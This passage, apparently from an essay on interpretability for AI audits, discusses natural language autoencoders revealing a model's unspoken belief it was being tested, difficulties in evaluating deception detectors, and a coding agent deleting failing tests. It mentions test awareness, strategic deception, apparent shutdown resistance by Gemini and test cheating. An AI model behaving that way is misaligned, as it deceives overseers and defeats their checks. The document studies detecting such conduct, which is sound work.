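In 2026 Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using a natural language autoencoder, the sentence-writing tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

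Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the first copy could write "a sad sailor" whenever the model suspects a test, and the second copy could learn what that means. Recovery would be perfect, but the description would mislead a human reader. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, also warns that the first copy can invent thoughts the model never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation when the context revealed it. They also checked the audit's findings with independent methods.

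These findings come from case studies, so they show that the tool can detect unspoken suspicions but not how often it misses one or reports one that isn't there. Auditors can accept a fairly high error rate if they treat each description as a lead to check. They would need a measured error rate to conclude, from a lack of descriptions that mention suspicion, that a model behaves as well in use as it does in tests.

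Developers also use interpretability tools after something has gone wrong. Lindsey mentions investigations into several security incidents, including one in which a Claude model misbehaved during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators know that a fault occurred but are unsure of its cause, so all the problems of rival explanations from the last section apply here too.

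Interpretability tools are changing quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The method did better than its predecessors on the team's own evaluations, but they ask readers to treat such updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting. An error rate that a developer measured for last year's tool may be a poor guide to the error rate of the tool used in the next audit.

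### Who decides what counts as deception?

A deception detector would be especially valuable in an audit, but it is especially hard to test because its developers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken or playing a role. To count as deceptive here, the model must know the truth and intend to mislead, so researchers need the kind of knowledge the detector is meant to provide before they can label an example.

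Gemini's apparent resistance to shutdown shows how easily a label can be wrong. Someone judging only by its actions would probably have put it in a collection of scheming models, and a detector that correctly classified it as not scheming would then have been scored as wrong.

Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test set contains 100 false answers labelled "deceptive", but 40 of them are honest mistakes. A perfect deception detector would flag only the 60 lies and score 60%, while a detector that only recognises false statements would flag all 100 and score 100%. More data from the same source would narrow the error bars around these scores, but the scores would be just as misleading.

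Researchers can label lies with more certainty if they instruct or train a model to lie, but those lies are again planted faults. An instructed lie may look different inside the model from one that serves the model's own ends. Nanda and colleagues warn that a detector might catch only lies that the model openly plans in its reasoning. It would then do very well on a test full of such lies but fail on the strategic deception that matters. They suggest looking for lies in natural settings, such as when a coding model is asked whether it faked its tests, but accept that it may be reasonable to wait for better examples.

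Cheating on a task is easier to label than deception, because investigators can often establish from the record what the model did. If a coding agent deleted the failing tests and got full marks, it cheated, regardless of its intent. Suppliers of detectors should therefore define the target property by such observable acts where possible. A buyer can check whether a detector flags runs in which the agent altered the tests, but currently cannot check whether it detects dishonest intent.

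### Does the search for useful results crowd out understanding?

Some critics of the pragmatic view share its goals. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's discoveries would change the world, and that researchers who plan for impact within ten years may never make such discoveries. Another replied that most progress comes from small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that tools based on model internals have extra overhead and then have to beat methods that don't use internals. It argues that the work that survives is whatever did best on the metric, which may not be the work that produced understanding.

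Nanda and colleagues concede part of this. They want some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, and they allow for exploration without a task, though they try to limit it to about two weeks before checking whether they can confirm the results on a task. They also report that Lindsey's successful team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during research.

The evidence so far can't settle this disagreement for research funding, because two years of poor results for autoencoders don't show what ten more years of basic research would bring. When a supplier recommends a tool, though, the buyer will rely on it now. A hospital choosing between an autoencoder and a linear probe needs to know which one detects more harmful requests, however much insight the autoencoder offers.

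A task score can't replace the rest of a specification, though. A steering vector's success on Sonnet 4.5 supports using it on similar models, but each new model is different, and developers now release several a year. Without an account of what the vector changes and when, they have to repeat the test for each one.
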